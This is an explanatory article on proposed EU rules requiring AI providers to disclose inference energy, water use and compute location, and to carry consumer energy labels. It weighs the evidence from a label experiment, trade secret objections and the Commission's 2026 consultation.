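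Klesel and Messer also explain a limit of the comparison with light bulbs. An incandescent bulb needs about 75 watts to produce 1,000 lumens and an LED about 11, so a buyer can save energy without losing any light. A smaller AI model usually performs worse than a larger one, so users reading an AI label would have to weigh energy use against a difference in quality that most of them can't easily judge.

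### What companies would have to publish

In a March 2026 paper, Ebert and colleagues, including Luccioni, proposed amending Article 53(1) of the AI Act and Annexes XI and XII to require providers of general-purpose models to publish how much energy and water inference uses and where the computation happens. They left out a full life-cycle assessment because it would need much more data and they wanted to avoid an excessive burden on providers.

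The Commission can amend the annexes itself, but they cover only documentation. A duty to publish would require changing Article 53, which only Parliament and the Council can do. They did not make that change in their July 2026 amendments.

The location rule would require a provider to name the computing region that handles queries from each country or state, and to say whether its power comes from the local grid or a dedicated source. Berget AI's eightfold difference between Sweden and Texas illustrates why location matters for emissions. The rule is also meant to address privacy. If a European's device sends data straight to a company's own server in the United States, EU data protection law doesn't count this as a transfer abroad, so the company doesn't have to disclose it as one.

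The authors also want annual energy, carbon and water totals for each AI system, such as ChatGPT or Claude. Companies would publish these with the number of queries, the median, mode and standard deviation of energy per query, and the share of cached answers (stored answers that the system reuses).

It is unclear who would report for an open model. Article 53 applies to the company that developed the model, but the companies that run it have the data on inference. OpenAI does both for ChatGPT, whereas an open model may run on the servers of many unrelated firms, and its developer cannot know how much energy they all use. The authors refer to "model providers" in one place and "AI system providers" in another without settling who would report.

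### Why the authors want both totals and details

The authors recommend publishing both a single annual figure and the detailed data behind it. The annual figure is easier to compare across companies, but outsiders need the detailed data to check it.

Suppose a company reports that its assistant used 365,000 MWh in a year and answered a billion queries a day, an average of 1 Wh per query. If it also reports a median of 0.24 Wh and a standard deviation of 0.5 Wh, the figures can't all describe the same energy use, because a median is never more than one standard deviation from the average. Either the total includes energy that the per-query figures leave out, or one of the numbers is wrong.

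Disclosing the share of answers reused from a cache helps in a similar way. Reused answers take very little energy, so a company that gets many repeated questions can report a low average even if its model is inefficient. In the example, if 30% of answers came from the cache, each newly generated answer used about 1.4 Wh.

These checks would catch careless reporting, but a company could still publish false numbers that agree with one another. The authors therefore want the AI Office to audit companies. They also want vetted researchers to have a right to request data, like the one Article 40 of the Digital Services Act gives them for very large online platforms. Consumer groups and other civil society organizations would be able to request information from providers and take action if the providers failed to comply.

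### Independent tests and a label for users

Providers would also have to submit their models for independent benchmarking, with the results on a public leaderboard. The authors argue that companies can otherwise pick whichever method makes them look best. They suggest that the AI Office and Europe's standards bodies endorse or build on the AI Energy Score, which tests every model with the same inputs on the same type of chip.

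Gemini would be difficult to test on the same chip as other models because it runs on Google's own processors. A test on Nvidia chips would have to leave it out or measure it on hardware that Google's customers don't use. Google could run the test on its own chips under supervision, but the result would reflect differences in hardware as well as in the model.

Users would see the result as a star rating. Luccioni and her co-authors would add an item to Article 6(1) of the Consumer Rights Directive, the EU law on what sellers must tell consumers before a contract. They want the rating shown on the provider's home page and again when someone signs up or starts using a model. They cite the repairability score that the EU added to the same article in 2024 as a precedent. Cloud companies would have to show the rating to business customers, and websites that host open models would have to show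 it alongside any available cost information.

The paper also proposes a right to choose a "green model", meaning the app's best-rated model that can produce the type of output the user needs. Reasoning would be off unless the user turned it on.

### Trade secrets

Ebert and colleagues expect companies to object that data on inference energy and location would reveal which hardware and software they use. They reply that too many other factors affect energy use, including the model's design, how many queries it processes together, and the data center's cooling. They call it "virtually impossible" to deduce a specific configuration from aggregate data, and conclude that trade secret protections do not apply.

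They are probably right that a single average would reveal little about a model's design. A figure of 0.24 Wh could come from a large model on busy, efficient chips or a smaller one on older chips that are often idle. But they are asking for much more than an average. A benchmark with fixed inputs and known hardware removes several of the unknowns, and a competitor who also knew how fast the model ran could rule out many possible designs.

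The Sustainable AI Group uses related reasoning in its CLEER estimates for Gemini, which combine Google's published energy figure with the model's observed performance, the power characteristics of Google's chips and assumptions about how Google deploys them. A competitor could work in the other direction, from a published energy figure to the deployments that fit it. This would give only a range of possible configurations, but even that could be commercially useful.

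The legal conclusion is even weaker. Under the EU's Trade Secrets Directive, information can qualify for protection if it has commercial value because it is secret and its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret, even if no one could use it to reverse-engineer a product. Rivals would see from daily query numbers how quickly a service is growing, and the authors acknowledge that companies may regard the detailed data as "commercially sensitive".

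However, the same directive leaves room for laws that require companies to publish even trade secrets in the public interest. The authors' better argument is therefore that the public's need for environmental information outweighs the companies' interest in secrecy. Legislators could also compromise by requiring companies to publish the totals and benchmark results but give query numbers and cache shares only to auditors and vetted researchers. Those people could still check the figures, but the public would have to trust their checks.

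### The small cost of one query

Someone who sends 50 prompts a day uses about 4.4 kWh a year, based on Google's figure of 0.24 Wh for a median Gemini prompt. That is roughly 0.04% of the 10,500 kWh that an average US household uses, so one could reasonably ask why anyone needs a label for it. Luccioni answered in a May 2026 interview with WIRED that people need the numbers even if they are tiny.

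One reason to agree with her is that without Google's published figure, people couldn't be fairly confident that a typical Gemini prompt uses little energy. Typical prompts also don't represent all use. The Sustainable AI Group estimates that a heavy session with an AI agent uses more than 100 times as much energy as a typical chat with the same model.

Small amounts also add up, as the paper's calculation about web search is meant to show. Ebert and colleagues write that Google's emissions from its own operations and purchased energy have risen 241% since 2019, despite more efficient hardware and software. That figure covers the whole company, so it doesn't show how much of the increase came from AI.

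This reply is a stronger argument for publishing totals than for labeling chatbots. Regulators and grid planners need to know how much energy a service uses overall, however little each query uses. Someone who asks a few questions a day would save very little energy by switching to a better-rated chatbot. Klesel and Messer suggest that a label may also have less effect on people who have heard that their own impact is negligible.

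### Whether labels change behavior

The 2026 paper cites studies in which energy labels encouraged people to buy more efficient appliances. Klesel and Messer tested the idea on AI in an online experiment with 365 people in the UK. Each participant chose one of two fictional language models and then used it for a short task.

A control group of 192 people saw only performance ratings, five stars for one model and three for the other. The remaining 173 also saw energy grades in the style of the EU label, an F for the five-star model and a B for the three-star model. Participants didn't know that both options ran on the same model, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini.

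Among people who saw the energy grades, 39.3% chose the three-star model, compared with 4.7% of the control group. Most people who saw the grades still chose the model with the F. The grades had a stronger effect on people with more pro-environmental attitudes.

This is a large effect for such a simple intervention. By comparison, Klesel and Messer cite research in which households cut their energy use by about 2% after learning how it compared with their neighbors'. But the experiment made the efficient choice easy. The session took about ten minutes, little depended on the quality of the answers, and the grade was one of the few things participants knew about each model. Klesel and Messer expect a smaller effect in everyday use and warn against applying the result to medical, legal or financial decisions.

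The experiment provides much less evidence about total energy use. Klesel and Messer suspected that people who had chosen the efficient model might feel entitled to use it more. They found no significant difference. The median number of prompts was 4.5 for the efficient model and 4 for the other, and the prompts were similar in length. However, they estimate that their test had only about a 5% chance of detecting a difference in the number of prompts, and a 12% chance for length. People could therefore have used the efficient model noticeably more without the study detecting it.

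People who chose the efficient model were less satisfied with it, with a median score of 5.33 against 6.00, and rated its quality lower. The authors call this a placebo effect because both groups used the same model, and those who expected worse answers seem to have perceived them as worse. But participants chose their own model, so the two groups may have differed in other ways that could explain the result. If the placebo effect is real, some people who pick an efficient model because of its label may later abandon it for no good reason.

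The proposed label could also confuse people about what the stars mean. In the experiment they stood for performance, but in the AI Energy Score they stand for energy efficiency. Someone who sees one star next to a powerful model might think the model is bad.

An energy label can only influence people who are making a choice. In *Imposing AI*, Beignon, Thibault and Maudet (2025) collected 90 examples of how companies promote AI features in 53 apps and other software. In the note-taking app Notion, for instance, users can easily open the AI assistant by accident because the space bar activates it. The researchers support more transparency but warn that energy labels "do not prevent users from intensifying their AI use". They didn't test any labels or measure energy use, and their examples came largely from software that they and their contacts use. Their warning is still plausible, because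 a rating on a chatbot's sign-up page won't affect someone who triggers an AI feature in a different app.

Luccioni and her co-authors largely accept this. They cite the same study, write that "transparency alone is not enough", and propose a lasting opt-out from AI summaries in search and from unnecessary AI features elsewhere. They admit it may be hard to say which features are unnecessary. Even with an opt-out, people could still choose to use more AI, and total energy use could keep rising.

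### Luccioni's interests

The paper recommends the AI Energy Score, which Luccioni and Gamazaychikov lead, as a basis for EU standards, the consumer label and the definition of a green model. For the label, it also accepts "a comparable visual grading system".

Both now also have a commercial interest in the subject through the Sustainable AI Group, which aims to help organizations make decisions about sustainable AI, according to Goldman (2026) in *The AI boom sidelined sustainability. Two researchers want to change that*. Trellis' *The computer scientist demystifying AI and sustainability* describes the group as a consulting firm, with Luccioni as its chief scientific officer. The group developed CLEER with companies including the online marketplace Etsy.

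A disclosure law would probably create work for the Sustainable AI Group, Luccioni's firm, because companies would need help interpreting the new figures. But it would also make some of the firm's work unnecessary. The firm calls CLEER "an estimate until there's something better" and says that trustworthy figures from providers can replace its own. The proposals would have placed a duty on Hugging Face, Luccioni's employer when she wrote the paper, because it hosts open models. She was calling for energy ratings in 2024, well before she co-founded the firm.

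There is no sign that the consulting business shaped the recommendations. But if the EU makes a rating mandatory, it would be better for a standards body to control the method than for people who advise the companies using it.

In line with her position on policy, Luccioni told Trellis that corporate customers should ask AI developers for energy and water figures, and do so together if they are afraid to ask alone. She said that competition gives them leverage and that it was time to start "playing the AI developers against each other". Large customers can do this without waiting for a new law, but a developer might give them the figures privately, which would not help the public.

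### The Commission's consultation on measurement and a label

The Commission is working on part of what Luccioni wants. In November 2024, Euronews (2024) quoted Kilian Gross, a head of unit at the AI Office, saying that once the Office had a method for measuring energy use, "we can put this in a delegated act". Irina Orssich, who led the Commission's AI policy, said at the same event that energy had come up when legislators were negotiating the Act but had been "hardly possible to measure".

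The consultation of April and May 2026 was a step toward such a method. According to Digital Watch's *Consultation opens on measuring AI energy consumption and emissions in the EU*, the Commission sent registered participants an anonymous questionnaire meant for companies and other organizations that develop or deploy general-purpose AI, and for their suppliers. It asked them how easily they could get the data needed to measure energy use in training and inference, and which performance indicators would be suitable. The Commission also planned to use the answers to help design a possible label for energy and emissions.

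The Commission and Luccioni's group agree that Europe needs a common method that includes inference, and both are interested in a label. A label that covers emissions would need location data, or at least an agreed average for the electricity supply, so the Commission may need some of the information on compute locations requested in the paper.

The authors and the Commission differ mainly on what companies would have to make public. The authors want to require a label, whereas the Commission has only described one as possible. Digital Watch's accounts of the consultation also mention no plan to publish annual totals or query numbers, or to give researchers access to data. Since the consultation targeted the industry, the Commission will have learned more about what data companies can easily provide than about what researchers and the public need.

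The AI Office promised an aggregated summary of the responses, without quoting anyone. It does not appear to have published one by early December 2026, and neither Luccioni nor the Sustainable AI Group seems to have commented publicly on the consultation.

The EU has moved faster on data centers. In September 2026 it proposed a sustainability label for them, with minimum performance standards to follow (Holt, 2026, *The EU will force data centers to disclose their energy and water*). Customers could use the label to compare data centers, but not to compare models running in the same data center.
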